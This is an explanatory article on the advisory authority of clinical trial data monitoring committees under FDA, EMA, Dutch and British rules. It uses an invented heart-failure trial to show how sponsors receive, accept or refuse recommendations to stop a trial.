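# Why clinical trial monitoring committees advise rather than decide

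## Who runs a clinical trial and what a monitoring committee does

A clinical trial is a study in which researchers give people a treatment to find out what it does. Large trials run for years, and results build up along the way. A data monitoring committee, also often called a data and safety monitoring board, is a small group of outside experts who examine those results while the trial is still running and recommend whether it should continue, change or stop. In almost all trials, someone else makes the decision.

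Not every trial has a monitoring committee. In its 2006 guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, recommended committees for trials that compare rates of death or serious illness. It considered them unnecessary for most other studies, including most early trials and short trials of drugs that relieve symptoms. US regulations require a committee only for emergency research conducted without patients' consent. The FDA issued a draft replacement for the guidance, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials*, in 2024, but it was not yet in effect in July 2026, so the 2006 guidance still applies.

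### The people around a trial

The sponsor is the company, agency or institution that takes responsibility for starting, managing and financing the trial, according to *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the European Medicines Agency (EMA) edition of the international standard for trials. A sponsor may be a drug company or a public funder such as the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). It can hand tasks to contractors but keeps overall responsibility for them. The trial follows a protocol, a document that sets out who may take part, what treatment they get and what the researchers will count as a result.

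Investigators are the doctors who carry out the protocol at each hospital. They recruit patients, look after them and report harms to the sponsor. Each investigator knows a lot about a few dozen patients but very little about the others in the trial.

In many large trials the sponsor also appoints a steering committee, usually made up of investigators, other experts and the sponsor's own people. The sponsor may delegate the trial's design and daily running to this committee, and may have the monitoring committee report to it as well.

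An ethics committee (in the United States, an institutional review board) must approve the trial before anyone can enrol. It reads the protocol and consent forms, reviews the trial again at intervals, and can suspend or end its approval. But a US trial may have a separate ethics committee for each hospital, and these committees do not normally see results compared by treatment. *Monitoring Committees*, a textbook chapter by DeMets, Furberg and Friedman, observes that in trials at many hospitals the ethics committees generally leave patient safety to the monitoring committee, because nobody else knows the outcomes across the whole study.

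The regulator reviews the protocol, receives reports of serious unexpected harms, inspects trial sites and eventually decides whether the product can be sold. FDA staff also generally avoid seeing interim results, because they may have to rule on the sponsor's requests to change the protocol.

The monitoring committee may have as few as three members. Most are clinicians in the relevant specialty, at least one is a statistician, and some committees add an ethicist or a person with the disease. FDA advises against appointing the trial's own investigators, people with a financial stake in the outcome, or people with strong known views on the treatment. A written charter sets out the committee's procedures. FDA concedes that the committee's independence is limited, because the sponsor generally picks the members, gives them their task and pays them.

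### An invented trial

Suppose a company called Tarn has developed a tablet for heart failure, a condition in which the heart pumps too weakly, and wants to know whether it keeps patients alive. Tarn plans to enrol 4,000 patients at 100 hospitals, give half of them the tablet and half a placebo (a pill with no active ingredient), and follow each patient for three years. It expects about 400 deaths among the 2,000 patients on placebo and hopes for 320 among the 2,000 on the tablet. A trial of this size would detect a benefit that large about nine times in ten.

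A computer assigns each patient to one group or the other at random, which is called randomisation. If doctors chose, they might give the tablet to their fitter patients, and a lower death rate would then reflect the patients' fitness. With 4,000 people assigned at random, the two groups should be alike in everything except the tablet, including in ways that nobody thought to measure.

The trial is blinded, meaning that the tablet and the placebo look identical and neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking which. Without blinding, patients who learned they were on placebo might drop out, and doctors might watch those on the drug more closely or record their symptoms differently.

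Tarn's protocol also schedules two interim analyses, one after 240 deaths and one after 480. At each, a statistician opens the treatment code and counts the deaths in each group. The first might come out in any of these ways:

| First interim analysis | Deaths on the tablet | Deaths on placebo | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tablet looks helpful | 100 | 140 | 240 |
| No visible difference | 118 | 122 | 240 |
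| Tablet looks harmful | 136 | 104 | 240 |

Tarn's managers can follow the last column, but it is the same in every row, so only someone with the treatment code can tell a promising trial from a dangerous one.

None of these rows settles the matter. If the tablet did nothing, chance alone would still produce a gap of 40 deaths or more, in either direction, in about one in a hundred such trials. Researchers commonly accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference where none exists, but according to DeMets, Furberg and Friedman, repeating the same test as data accumulate raises that risk to about 8% with two looks and about 14% with five. A protocol therefore normally sets stricter thresholds, known as stopping boundaries, for the interim looks.

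### Why the results stay with the committee

FDA says that, in general, only the committee's members and the statistician who prepares the figures should have access to unblinded interim results, meaning results compared by treatment group. Tarn, the sponsor, pays for the trial and is legally responsible for it, but it is not supposed to know how its own tablet is performing during the trial.

The main reason is that trials sometimes need changing while they are running. Suppose the first look showed no difference in deaths, and a year later another company reports that similar drugs keep heart patients out of hospital without prolonging life. Tarn might reasonably want to change its main outcome from death to "death or hospital admission". If nobody at Tarn has seen the comparison, the change is a response to outside news. But if Tarn's managers know that deaths are level and admissions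 are lower on the tablet, they are adding an outcome on which their drug is already ahead. They may have acted in good faith, but no outsider could tell, and the FDA points out that this kind of bias can't be measured or corrected afterwards.

Doctors would react as well. An investigator who heard that 100 patients had died in one group and 140 in the other might hesitate to enter another patient in a trial where half the patients get a dummy pill. Early gaps often aren't real, but recruitment would falter and the trial might never show whether this one was.

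FDA worried that even one employee who knew the interim results could unintentionally reveal them through facial expression or body language, or that others would believe this had happened, which damages the trial's credibility nearly as much. A publicly traded company has another reason not to know a drug's interim results, because that knowledge can create problems under securities law.

People disagree more about the statistician. DeMets, Califf and colleagues (2004), in *Issues in regulatory guidelines for data monitoring committees*, the report of a workshop on FDA's plans, noted that a large industry trial typically has statisticians in three jobs: one helps the steering committee design the trial, another prepares the interim figures for the monitoring committee, and another sits on that committee as a voting member. FDA wanted the person who prepares the figures to be independent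 of the sponsor and to have no part in running the trial. In NIH trials, however, one senior statistician commonly prepared the figures and also advised the steering committee. Defenders of the NIH practice argued that this person knew the trial best and would make fewer mistakes. Their concern was reasonable, because a statistician who doesn't know the protocol or the disease can badly mislead a committee. FDA accepted that the arrangement had mostly worked well, but objected because a trial occasionally has to change midway, and a statistician who knows the interim results would then be present when people discuss the change.

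### Open and closed sessions

A committee cannot work in complete isolation because it needs information from the people who run the trial, so its meetings are usually split. In the open session, the committee talks with the sponsor, the steering committee and sometimes investigators or FDA staff about recruitment, drop-outs, late data and news from other studies. Tarn might explain, for example, that 15 hospitals are slow to send their forms. All figures shown in this session are totals for both groups together.

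After the guests leave, only the committee and the statistician who prepared the figures stay for the closed session, where they review deaths and side effects by treatment group. Some printed reports label the groups A and B in case somebody loses a copy, but FDA recommends that the members know which is which, since they cannot otherwise weigh a drug's benefits against its harms. The committee can also meet alone in an executive session, which matters most when a sponsor has insisted on attending the closed session.

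The committee's report is split the same way. The sponsor gets the open half, and the committee keeps the closed half and its minutes until the trial ends. Even totals that combine the treatment groups can hint at the results. If Tarn expected 240 deaths by a certain date and counted 150, people would start guessing about the treatment's effect. FDA therefore advises giving pooled outcome figures only to people who need them to do their jobs.

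Practice has been looser than this. DeMets, Califf and colleagues cite a 1995 survey of NIH trials, which found that NIH staff who worked on a trial usually stayed for the whole committee meeting and that the trial's leaders did so 30% of the time. Some have argued that government staff may attend because a public funder has no commercial interest in the result. Others would hold public funders to the same rule as companies.

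### What the committee can recommend

FDA states that committees most often recommend continuing the study as designed, and that their report to the sponsor can then be a single sentence saying so. If Tarn's committee saw 118 deaths in one group and 122 in the other at its first look, it would very probably send that one-sentence report.

The committee can also recommend that the trial continue with changes. If the tablet seemed to damage the kidneys of the oldest patients, the committee might propose a lower dose, a blood test before entry or an age limit. It might ask the investigators to tell current and future patients about the new risk. If it needs more information before it can judge, it can recommend temporarily halting enrolment, treatment or both.

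Committees usually recommend stopping a trial for good because of safety, overwhelming benefit or futility, according to *The role of data and safety monitoring boards in implementation trials* (2020). Futility means that the trial is very unlikely to show the benefit it was designed to show. If Tarn's second look had shown 241 deaths on the tablet and 239 on placebo, the trial would have had little chance of showing a clear benefit, and the committee might have seen no point in exposing the remaining patients to the side effects. A committee may also recommend stopping because recruitment has failed or because another trial has already answered the question.

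FDA considers it usually appropriate to demand less rigorous proof of harm than of benefit. At Tarn's first look, 136 deaths on the tablet against 104 on placebo might persuade a committee to recommend stopping, but the same gap in the tablet's favour would not. However, DeMets, Furberg and Friedman warn that if a trial of a widely prescribed treatment stops early for harm, the evidence may be too thin to change doctors' habits, and the patients in the trial will then have run the risk for nothing.

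Any recommendation other than "continue" also reveals something about the interim results to the sponsor. Tarn cannot decide sensibly whether to lower the dose unless it knows why the committee wants it lowered. FDA says the committee should share its reasoning and only the data needed for the decision, and the sponsor should restrict who sees that data until it has accepted or rejected the advice. If it rejects the advice, the trial continues with some people at the company knowing interim results that would normally be kept from them.

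### Where the arrangement came from

The model grew out of the Coronary Drug Project, an American trial that began enrolling in 1965. It compared five drugs that alter blood fats with placebo in 8,341 people who had survived a heart attack, and ran at 53 sites under the National Heart Institute, part of NIH. The trial had a Policy Board of senior scientists from outside it, but the Institute was unsure how best to organise such a large trial, and in 1967 it commissioned a report from a committee led by Bernard Greenberg.

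The Greenberg Report, in the passages that DeMets, Furberg and Friedman reproduce, describes a policy board or advisory committee of senior experts who contribute no data to the trial as "almost essential". It also calls for a way to end a trial early if the data answer the question sooner than expected, the trial can no longer reach its aims, or scientific advances have made it outdated. If the Institute had to end a trial early, it was to do so "only with the advice and on the recommendation of consultants".

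Under that wording, the Institute, as sponsor, could not end a trial unless outside advisers had recommended it, but it did not have to end one if they recommended stopping.

Until 1968 the project's investigators received the accumulating outcome data. In April of that year the Policy Board recommended withholding the data from them and proposed a Safety Monitoring Committee to review it regularly. Most of the committee's first members would be considered insiders today: Institute staff, people from the data centre, the chairman of the steering committee, the head of the laboratory that read the heart tracings, and one statistician from outside. They reported to the Policy Board, which advised the Institute. The Institute's successor later merged the two bodies, with a few exceptions, into a single external board for each trial. Other parts of NIH adopted variations of this model, and drug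 companies followed as more of them ran trials that counted deaths.

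## Who decides when a committee recommends stopping

Suppose Tarn's first interim analysis had shown 136 deaths on the tablet and 104 on placebo, and the monitoring committee had voted to recommend stopping. The next morning, hospitals would still be enrolling patients, and patients already on the tablet would still be taking it, because the committee's vote doesn't stop the trial. Tarn, or a steering committee acting for Tarn, decides whether to stop or continue.

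A committee has advisory authority when someone else is free to refuse its recommendations. If its authority were binding, Tarn would have to carry out whatever the committee decided. When the committee only advises, refusing does not in itself break any rule. Doing nothing has the same effect as refusing, so if Tarn's executives can't agree, or can't all meet until the following week, the trial continues in the meantime.

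### The American rules

In its 2006 guidance, FDA wrote that a committee advises the sponsor "in almost all cases". The sponsor decides whether to accept a recommendation to stop, and FDA "will rarely, if ever, tell a sponsor which decision to make". FDA will, however, discuss what stopping would mean for the product. A trial that stops early because the drug works may leave too little data on side effects, on how long the benefit lasts or on particular groups of patients. FDA recommended that sponsors raise these questions while setting the stopping boundaries.

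In the draft replacement, announced in February 2024, FDA still leaves the final decision on discontinuing a trial to the sponsor, and it dropped the qualifier "in almost all cases." It made larger changes to its advice on when sponsors should consult the agency. In 2006 FDA wrote that a safety stop "often" obliges the sponsor to contact it promptly, and in the draft it removed the "often." For trials that stop for benefit, FDA previously encouraged sponsors to come back for another discussion if a recommendation raised new issues, but in the draft it says only that they may discuss the recommendation.

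Neither document is law. FDA uses "should" in its guidance for recommendations. The sponsor's power comes from the regulations, which make it responsible for starting and monitoring the trial. Those regulations seldom require a committee, so a committee has roughly the powers the sponsor has agreed to give it, usually in the charter, which either side may draft and the other must accept.

An NIH institute has Tarn's role in trials that NIH sponsors. *Data and Safety Monitoring Boards in NIH Clinical Trials*, a 2013 review by the inspector general of NIH's parent department, the Department of Health and Human Services, found that the boards were meeting NIH's guidance but faced some problems that might affect their work. It describes these boards, too, as making recommendations. The practical difference is that NIH customarily lets its staff stay for the closed session. An institute may therefore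 know the results before the advice arrives, and its staff may already have argued about the recommendation, whereas Tarn's managers would hear everything for the first time.

The international standard, ICH E6(R3), follows the same principle. That revision dates from 2025, and FDA cites the previous version in its draft.

### The European answers, and who wanted what

European regulators have been blunter about the committee's lack of power, and they ask more of a sponsor who refuses its advice. In *Questions and answers on Data Monitoring Committees issues* (2020), the European Medicines Agency says a committee's recommendations do not bind the sponsor, because the sponsor carries the ultimate responsibility for the trial. It adds that, of the two, "only the Sponsor has the capability" to stop a study.

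But the EMA also expects a sponsor that refuses a recommendation to document its reasons. If the committee recommended stopping or substantially changing the trial, the agency "strongly" advises the sponsor to notify the ethics committees and national regulators as well. The Netherlands has a stricter reporting rule. In Tarn's case, the company would have to explain in writing why it was continuing after 136 deaths against 104, and it would be unwise to withhold that explanation from the ethics committees and regulators.

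The agency had put a draft out for comment from August 2018 to July 2019, and ten organisations and individuals replied. The European Medicines Agency's *Overview of comments received* (2021) prints their requests beside the agency's responses, so it is possible to see what each wanted and got. The requests that bear on the committee's authority were these:

| Who asked | What they wanted | What the EMA did |
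|---|---|---|
| EFPIA, the European drug industry's federation | Notice to ethics committees and regulators only when the sponsor refuses advice to stop or to change the trial substantially | Agreed |
| EFPIA | A statement of where the sponsor should send or keep its reasons for refusing | Declined, as too detailed |
| Rita Hattemer-Apostel, of the Zurich firm Verdandi | A record of the sponsor's decision after every recommendation, accepted or refused | Declined, as extra administration |
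| AGAH, a German association for human pharmacology | An exception where the protocol sets out the committee's stopping role in advance | Declined |
| The association of German medical ethics committees | The sponsor's reasons sent to investigators with the committee's advice when the two disagree | Did not adopt it |
| Germany's medicines regulator and a group of national trial regulators | Contact with committees during routine supervision of a trial | Declined, keeping it for exceptional public health concerns |

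The industry got the limit, which was the change it most needed. Minor modifications are common, and without the limit a sponsor that rejected a small suggestion, such as one about blood tests, would have had to consider writing to every ethics committee.

AGAH's request matters more for the question of who decides because it concerns protocols that state in advance that the trial should stop if the results cross a certain line. The EMA replied that the committee should preferably remain an adviser even then, although the sponsor has already agreed to the rule. EFPIA similarly asked for an exception for design changes planned in advance. The agency answered that the sponsor "adopts" the advice and the committee does not change the study, so the sponsor still has to act even when the rule was fixed years earlier.

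The regulators based their request on experience, telling the EMA that authorities and a committee had already communicated through a contractor so that the sponsor did not learn the results. The EMA accepted that such contact is sometimes necessary, and also accepted EFPIA's demand that the sponsor be involved.

### From the closed session to the recommendation

Delay can begin before anyone sees worrying data, because committees meet on a schedule and a harm that emerges just after one meeting may wait for the next. *Antibiotic therapy in viral airway infections (ATHENIAN)* is the protocol for a trial of stopping antibiotics in patients whose infection turns out to be viral. The trial's committee was to meet after 40, 100 and 200 patients had completed the trial. It held its first meeting in May 2023 and its second in October 2025. The committee for the head and neck cancer trial in *CompARE*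 meets yearly during recruitment and can call an emergency meeting over a safety problem, which helps if someone notices the problem between scheduled meetings.

The committee has to judge whether the results justify a recommendation, even when they cross a stopping boundary. FDA says that committees usually recommend stopping in that case but are not obliged to. For example, a committee might not recommend stopping if a new side effect has made it unclear whether a drug that clearly works does more good than harm.

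A charter or protocol can also restrict when the committee gives advice. In *The REstart or STop Antithrombotics Randomised Trial (RESTART)*, the protocol of a trial in people who have had a bleed in the brain, the committee advises the steering committee's chair only if the results give "proof beyond reasonable doubt" that the treatment is clearly right or clearly wrong for some or all patients, and are likely to change how doctors treat future patients. As a guide, the investigators suggest that such proof may require a difference of at least three standard errors. A standard error is the typical size of a difference produced by chance alone.

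At Tarn's first look, with 240 deaths in total, the standard error of the gap between the groups is about 15.5 deaths (the square root of 240), so three standard errors are roughly 47 deaths. The bad result of 136 against 104 is a gap of 32, or about two standard errors, so a committee that kept strictly to RESTART's guide would say nothing to Tarn. Another committee with the same data, free to accept weaker evidence of harm than of benefit, might recommend stopping. The sponsor has the final decision in both cases, but in the first it would not know there was a decision to make.

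If the committee is leaning towards stopping, the EMA wants it to first review the trial's data and any relevant evidence from elsewhere with outside experts in closed session. This is sensible when the committee lacks, for instance, a kidney specialist, but it takes time to find the experts, check them for conflicts of interest and bind them to secrecy. The agency suggests that recruitment may pause meanwhile. However, the committee has no power to pause recruitment or stop the trial, so it would have to ask the sponsor, who would know from the request alone that something was wrong.

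### Delivering the advice and deciding who sees the results

FDA considers it valuable for a committee to deliver its recommendation both in writing and orally, with an opportunity for questions. The sponsor can later circulate the written version to ethics committees and FDA. In the conversation, Tarn's representative can ask how certain the committee is, or whether the trial could continue at a lower dose.

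Monitoring committees send their advice to different people in different trials. RESTART's committee reports to the independent chair of the steering committee. In *CompARE* the committee reports to the trial management group, which runs the trial from day to day and passes the findings on to the steering committee. This adds a step, and perhaps several days in an urgent case. It also means that the advice first reaches the group that has put the most work into the trial.

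The monitoring committee should release only the data the sponsor needs for its decision, and how much it needs depends on the recommendation. To judge advice to stop, Tarn would need the number of deaths in each group and probably their causes, but not the hospital admissions broken down by age. *ATHENIAN* has a much stricter rule, under which the steering committee hears only whether the monitoring committee recommends continuing or discontinuing, and does not get the interim results. This protects the trial well if it continues. But a steering committee told only that the recommendation is to discontinue has little basis for disagreeing, and would probably either accept it or ask for more information.

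If the trial continues, anyone who has seen the interim results can no longer safely help run it. FDA addresses a related case, in which a company wants interim results to plan a factory or another trial. It advises the sponsor to send the committee written questions, preferably ones with yes or no answers, and to share the replies only with named employees who need them. Those employees should then stay out of the trial's management. The same precautions would suit a sponsor weighing a recommendation to stop.

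This tends to move the decision to more senior people. The EMA suggests that, in a dispute, the monitoring committee should meet people who are independent of the trial and senior enough to decide, typically higher management. Tarn's heart failure team, which knows the drug best, would not see the figures, while executives who may not have read the protocol for two years would need a briefing on it. If a steering committee decides instead, its investigators would return to their own hospitals knowing that more patients were dying on the tablet.

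### When the sponsor disagrees

A sponsor may have reasonable grounds to refuse. It may know that one country has been slow to report deaths, or that an earlier trial of the same drug showed a similar early gap that later vanished. The EMA therefore asks both sides to make every effort to reconcile their views. If they fail, it suggests that the committee, the outside experts and the senior managers hold a closed meeting and reach a common decision.

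The EMA's main worry is that investigators at the hospitals would be in "an impossible situation" if they heard that the committee wanted to stop the trial and the sponsor wanted to continue. Some would withdraw, others would become selective about whom they enrolled, and the trial could be ruined without anybody having decided to end it. If the committee and sponsor cannot agree, the EMA accepts that the committee "may see no choice but to contact" the ethics committee or the regulator, either of which can halt a trial.

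The procedure has no deadline, and the trial continues through each stage unless the sponsor pauses it. A sponsor that wants to continue loses nothing by asking for another analysis or meeting. The delay does Tarn little harm, but it matters to the 2,000 patients who are still taking the tablet. The committee has to judge for itself whether the sponsor is still deliberating or is stalling.

### Telling regulators, doctors and ethics committees

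For safety concerns, FDA wants the sponsor to begin discussions with the agency as soon as possible, and before it suspends or ends the trial. Because this could cause delay, there is an exception for imminent hazards to participants, when the sponsor should make the necessary changes as quickly as possible instead of waiting for approval. The EMA has the same exception. If the committee recommends ending one treatment group because of harm, the sponsor acts at once and files the protocol amendment afterwards.

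In both systems, the sponsor handles communication with regulators. Under the EMA's answers, the committee normally has no direct contact with regulators, and in the rare case where FDA wanted to speak to a committee, it too would go through the sponsor. Regulators therefore normally learn of the committee's advice from the sponsor, which is a good reason for the committee to put it in writing.

US regulations also create a reporting duty that a refusal does not remove. Doctors can recognise some harms from a single case, such as agranulocytosis, a sudden collapse in white blood cells that drugs are known to cause. Other harms look like the disease itself. People with heart failure often develop kidney failure, so a doctor who saw one case in Tarn's trial would not suspect the tablet. If the committee found 60 cases on the tablet and 30 on placebo, the difference would be evidence that the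 tablet was causing harm. The people responsible for reporting that harm would not know about it until the committee told them.

For that reason, FDA explains, the safety reporting rule (21 CFR 312.32) requires the sponsor to investigate a committee's recommendation about such events as something it may have to report. If the sponsor finds a reasonable possibility that the drug caused the excess, it must submit the finding to FDA with the supporting evidence, which could include the committee's report. It may also have to send an analysis to every investigator in the trial. Tarn could therefore reject the advice to stop and still have to report the kidney findings to FDA and a hundred hospitals.

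A weakness of the rule is that it depends on the sponsor's own conclusion. If Tarn decides that 60 against 30 is a coincidence, it has no duty to file the report. To partly address this, FDA recommends but does not require that sponsors tell it about every safety recommendation from a committee, including those about events that aren't serious.

News reaches ethics committees more slowly. In US drug trials the sponsor informs the investigators, who generally inform their own ethics committees, so a trial at 100 hospitals may depend on 100 investigators each sending a message. FDA notes that the sponsor can arrange to report directly, which may be preferable where one central ethics committee covers the whole trial. Some trial protocols require notice to the ethics committee. In *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC*, the protocol of a bowel cancer trial, the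 steering committee makes the final decision but sends the ethics committee all the monitoring committee's reports and identifies any advice it has not followed.

The rules are least clear about when investigators should be told. The EMA says they should hear immediately about important safety advice that affects patient care or recruitment, and about advice to stop once the sponsor has adopted it. If the sponsor has not adopted it, the agency points to the reconciliation procedure. A disputed recommendation to stop for safety seems to fall under both rules, so investigators should hear immediately but should not receive two opposing views. The German ethics committees had asked for the advice and the sponsor's reasons to be sent together, which would have resolved this conflict, but the agency did not adopt their request. In practice, investigators will probably hear nothing until the dispute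 is over.

### How often sponsors follow the advice

The rules settle who has formal authority, but the committee may have much more influence over what happens than its formal authority suggests. To reject its advice, Tarn's executives would have to overrule the only people who had studied the results, based on a short briefing, and they alone would be responsible for the decision if more patients died. They would also leave a record of doing so. FDA may ask for the committee's meeting records once the trial is complete, and it recommends that the sponsor keep the data behind each interim analysis.

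A committee has the most influence when the sponsor knows least about the results. The EMA wants most planned changes to follow criteria fixed in advance, so that the committee can recommend a change without showing the sponsor any results. A sponsor that adopts such a recommendation formally makes the decision, but the committee has made the judgement. But a sponsor can also limit a committee's influence long before any dispute, through its choice of members or a charter that sets a high threshold for giving advice, and neither would show up as a refusal to follow advice.

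There appears to be no published survey of how often sponsors refuse a committee's recommendation, or how long they take to act on one. Trial reports are a poor source for this information. *A systematic review of the reporting of Data Monitoring Committees' roles*, which looked at trials in children, cites earlier studies suggesting that published reports include too little about committees' work for readers to assess their recommendations. *ATHENIAN*'s investigators are more open than most, and state in their protocol that the committee recommended continuing after each of its first two meetings. Hattemer-Apostel's proposal would have created a record of every decision in every European trial, from which a researcher with access could have made a count.

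Even in a good survey, researchers would have to choose carefully what to count. Most recommendations are to continue as planned, and a sponsor has little reason to refuse those. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 recommendations were to continue and 50 were to stop or change the trial, and that sponsors refused 10 of the 50. The refusal rate would be 1% of all recommendations but 20% of those to stop or change the trial. Researchers would also have to decide whether a sponsor that agreed to stop after four months of meetings had followed the advice.

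## Arrangements between advice and a veto

A sponsor could be free to ignore its monitoring committee or bound to obey it, and there are several arrangements in between. The table uses Tarn's trial to show seven of them. In each row, the committee has seen 136 deaths on the tablet against 104 on placebo and has recommended stopping.

| Arrangement | What Tarn can do | Known example |
|---|---|---|
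| Plain advice | Refuse without giving reasons | The usual position in the United States |
| Duty to explain | Refuse, if it records its reasons | The EMA's advice to sponsors |
| Refusal reported to a third party | Refuse, if it sends the advice and its reasons to an outside body | The Netherlands |
| Arbiter | Refuse only if someone else agrees | Model charter clauses, and an in-house version at a US government research centre |
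| Power to suspend | Argue for restarting a trial that the committee has already halted | None known for a monitoring committee |
| Safety veto | Decide everything except whether to continue after a finding of harm | None known |
| Full binding authority | Carry out whatever the committee decides | None known |

A duty to explain or report a refusal leaves the decision with Tarn and changes only who hears about it. An arbiter decides instead of Tarn, but only when there is a dispute.

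Even purely advisory arrangements differ slightly. The University of Leicester (2026) has its monitoring committees advise the sponsor "directly or indirectly". The University of Warwick requires a trial's steering committee to review recommendations promptly, which is at least a duty to respond. But the steering committee then only advises on whether to continue, so a recommendation to stop may pass through two advisory committees before anyone decides.

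### The Dutch rule

In the Netherlands, a monitoring committee's advice normally goes only to the sponsor, under the study submission instructions in *K5 Data Safety Monitoring Board (DSMB)* from CCMO, the national body that oversees ethics committees. If the sponsor decides not to follow the advice fully, it must send the advice to the ethics committee that reviewed the trial, with a letter explaining why. The ethics committee can also ask for all of the monitoring committee's advice if it sees a reason to. The same rule appears in CCMO's *K5 Charter DSMB*.

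CCMO's *Model onderzoeksprotocol* (2015), a template for Dutch trial protocols, includes two ready-made sentences on this rule. Almost the same sentences appear in *Comparing the efficacy of a web-assisted calprotectin-based treatment algorithm (IBD-live)* (Heida, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2015), the protocol for a trial of home monitoring in 180 teenagers with bowel disease. That protocol came out a few months before this edition of the template, so an earlier edition presumably had them too. *Physiological-based cord clamping in very preterm infants* (Knol, Brouwer and colleagues, 2022) keeps the wording but replaces "the sponsor" with the hospital that started the trial and its steering committee.

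A Dutch sponsor has to write to the ethics committee if it does not fully follow the monitoring committee's advice, even if it accepts most of the advice and declines only one blood test. The EMA's request for notification is narrower, because the European drug industry persuaded the agency to limit it to advice about stopping a trial or changing it substantially.

If Tarn ran its trial in the Netherlands and refused to stop, the ethics committee would receive the monitoring committee's recommendation together with Tarn's reasons for rejecting it. The ethics committee would already know the monitoring committee, because CCMO requires ethics committees to approve a monitoring committee's membership and charter before the trial begins. Tarn would still make the first decision, but it would have to defend that decision to the ethics committee, which could reverse it by withdrawing its approval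 of the trial.

CCMO's model protocol sets no deadline for reporting refused advice, though it gives the sponsor seven days to report a death and fifteen days to report most other serious events or the early end of a trial. The sponsor also decides for itself whether it has refused. If Tarn's executives spend two months asking for further analyses, they can say they haven't decided yet, and the ethics committee may hear nothing.

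The third party's independence from the sponsor also matters. In the trial by Heida and colleagues, the investigators, two of the three monitoring committee members and the ethics committee that approved the protocol all belonged to one university hospital in Groningen. That is probably harmless in a trial of a website for teenagers whose disease is under control, but would be worrying in a trial of a risky drug. The steering committee in the trial by Knol and colleagues consists entirely of people from the participating hospitals, so the ethics committee would be the first outsider to judge a refusal.

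Dutch ethics committees must by now hold some of these letters. A researcher with access to the files could count them, but no one appears to have published a count. The count would not give a refusal rate, because sponsors don't normally file the advice they accept.

### Arbiters and disagreement clauses

When a monitoring committee recommends ending recruitment, it usually meets the steering committee or sponsor to discuss the recommendation. They usually agree on what to do, and occasionally they agree to continue the trial. For the rare cases when they disagree, one proposal in the medical literature is to convene another group, which could include members of both committees, representatives of the sponsor and some independent people. This might keep the dispute from escalating. It would also protect a steering committee that continued a trial against the monitoring committee's advice,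 because others would have shared in the decision.

The *Charter for DMCs*, a template from DAMOCLES, a British research project on monitoring committees, has a heading under which the trial team writes down what will happen if the monitoring committee disagrees with the body it reports to. The team can name the committee whose view will prevail or choose a way of resolving the disagreement, such as having a further committee adjudicate. Dutch STRIDER, a trial of sildenafil in pregnancy, used the template's headings in its *DSMB Charter STRIDER* (2015).

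DAMOCLES's sample wording is weaker than that. If the monitoring committee has serious concerns about the steering committee's decision, the two groups meet, and everyone at the meeting will often have to see the confidential results. The meeting is chaired by either a senior member of the trials office, who works for the people running the trial, or an outside expert with no direct involvement. The sample doesn't cover what happens if the two groups still disagree. If Tarn copied the text into its charter, it would be agreeing to a meeting but could still refuse the monitoring committee's advice afterwards.

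To create a real arbiter, the charter would have to state who chooses the arbiter, whether the ruling binds Tarn, how long the arbiter has to rule, and whether patients keep taking the tablet in the meantime. The last point is the easiest to forget and probably matters most to the patients. If the trial continued while the arbiter spent six weeks reading the data, Tarn would in effect get its way for those six weeks.

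If Tarn wrote that the monitoring committee had "primacy", the committee would have binding authority by agreement. DAMOCLES also has a heading where the team states whether the committee is advisory or executive (able to make decisions), with a note that advisory is customary. So a sponsor could grant full binding authority, or a veto limited to safety, by filling in a standard form differently. No published charter appears to do either, but many charters are never made public, so some may exist.

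Loose wording can make a committee look more powerful than it is. In its model protocol, CCMO tells researchers to define the criteria on which the monitoring committee "may decide to terminate the trial prematurely", but the template text directly below allows the sponsor to reject the committee's advice.

The closest thing to a working arbiter between a monitoring committee and a sponsor is an official inside the sponsor. The Center for Cancer Research, part of the US National Cancer Institute, sponsors its own trials. Under the institute's *Independent Data and Safety Oversight Policy* (2024), the centre's sponsor office will generally follow a monitoring committee's recommendations, and it needs the approval of the centre's Clinical Director to depart from them.

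The Clinical Director works for the same centre, so this is not independent arbitration. But it makes refusing harder than accepting, because only a refusal needs a second approval. It also makes one named person responsible for the refusal. A company could easily do the same, for example by requiring its chief medical officer to sign any refusal. This would add almost no work when the sponsor and the committee agree.

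### Advice to a steering committee with outside members

In Britain, the monitoring committee usually advises a partly independent trial steering committee. The Medical Research Council, a public funder, set out this structure in guidelines in 1998, and British trials widely adopted it. A management group runs the trial, the monitoring committee reviews the results, and the steering committee considers the monitoring committee's recommendations and makes decisions. The steering committee includes some of the trial's own investigators, but also an independent chair and at least two other independent members.

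Harman, Conroy and colleagues, in *Exploring the role and function of trial steering committees*, convened seven experienced statisticians, clinicians and trial specialists to discuss how these committees should work. The panel wanted independent members to outnumber the trial team's voting members whenever the committee makes decisions, so that people with a stake in the trial could not outvote them. One large British funding programme already required a 75% independent majority, and the panel considered its own rule more flexible.

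Independence was hard to secure. One panellist objected that committee members whom a funder can dismiss are not really independent of that funder. The panel preferred to let the sponsor appoint and dismiss members, which seems open to the same objection.

The panel thought that when the monitoring committee recommends stopping a trial for benefit or harm, the steering committee should ask whether the recommendation was unanimous, and its independent members, but not its investigators, should see the interim results. If the trial continued, the independent members would keep their seats and the minutes would record who had seen the data. One panellist said of this arrangement, "I think you just live with it." FDA, by contrast, generally wants people who know the interim results to stay out of a trial's management.

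The panel also worried that a steering committee without a statistician would have to find and brief one while patients were still receiving the treatment. It therefore recommended that steering committees be on standby whenever a monitoring committee meets, so that the monitoring committee's chair could contact the steering committee's chair or the lead investigator at once. In a routine case, DAMOCLES expects the monitoring committee to send its letter within about three weeks, which would be far too slow if the treatment seemed to be killing people.

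This model gives the monitoring committee no more formal power than Tarn's committee has. Its advantage is that most of the people who can refuse the advice have no stake in the product. This protection is incomplete, because the panel accepted that the sponsor ultimately decides whether to stop a trial. The panel also had few real disputes to draw on, so Harman and colleagues suggested collecting case studies.

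### Suspending first and deciding later

Under every arrangement described so far, the trial continues while people argue. If the committee had the power to suspend, the trial would stop during the argument instead. Tarn's committee could halt the trial on the evening of its vote, and Tarn would have to persuade someone else that it was safe to restart. The committee wouldn't need to be sure that the tablet was harmful, only worried enough to want a second opinion before more patients took it.

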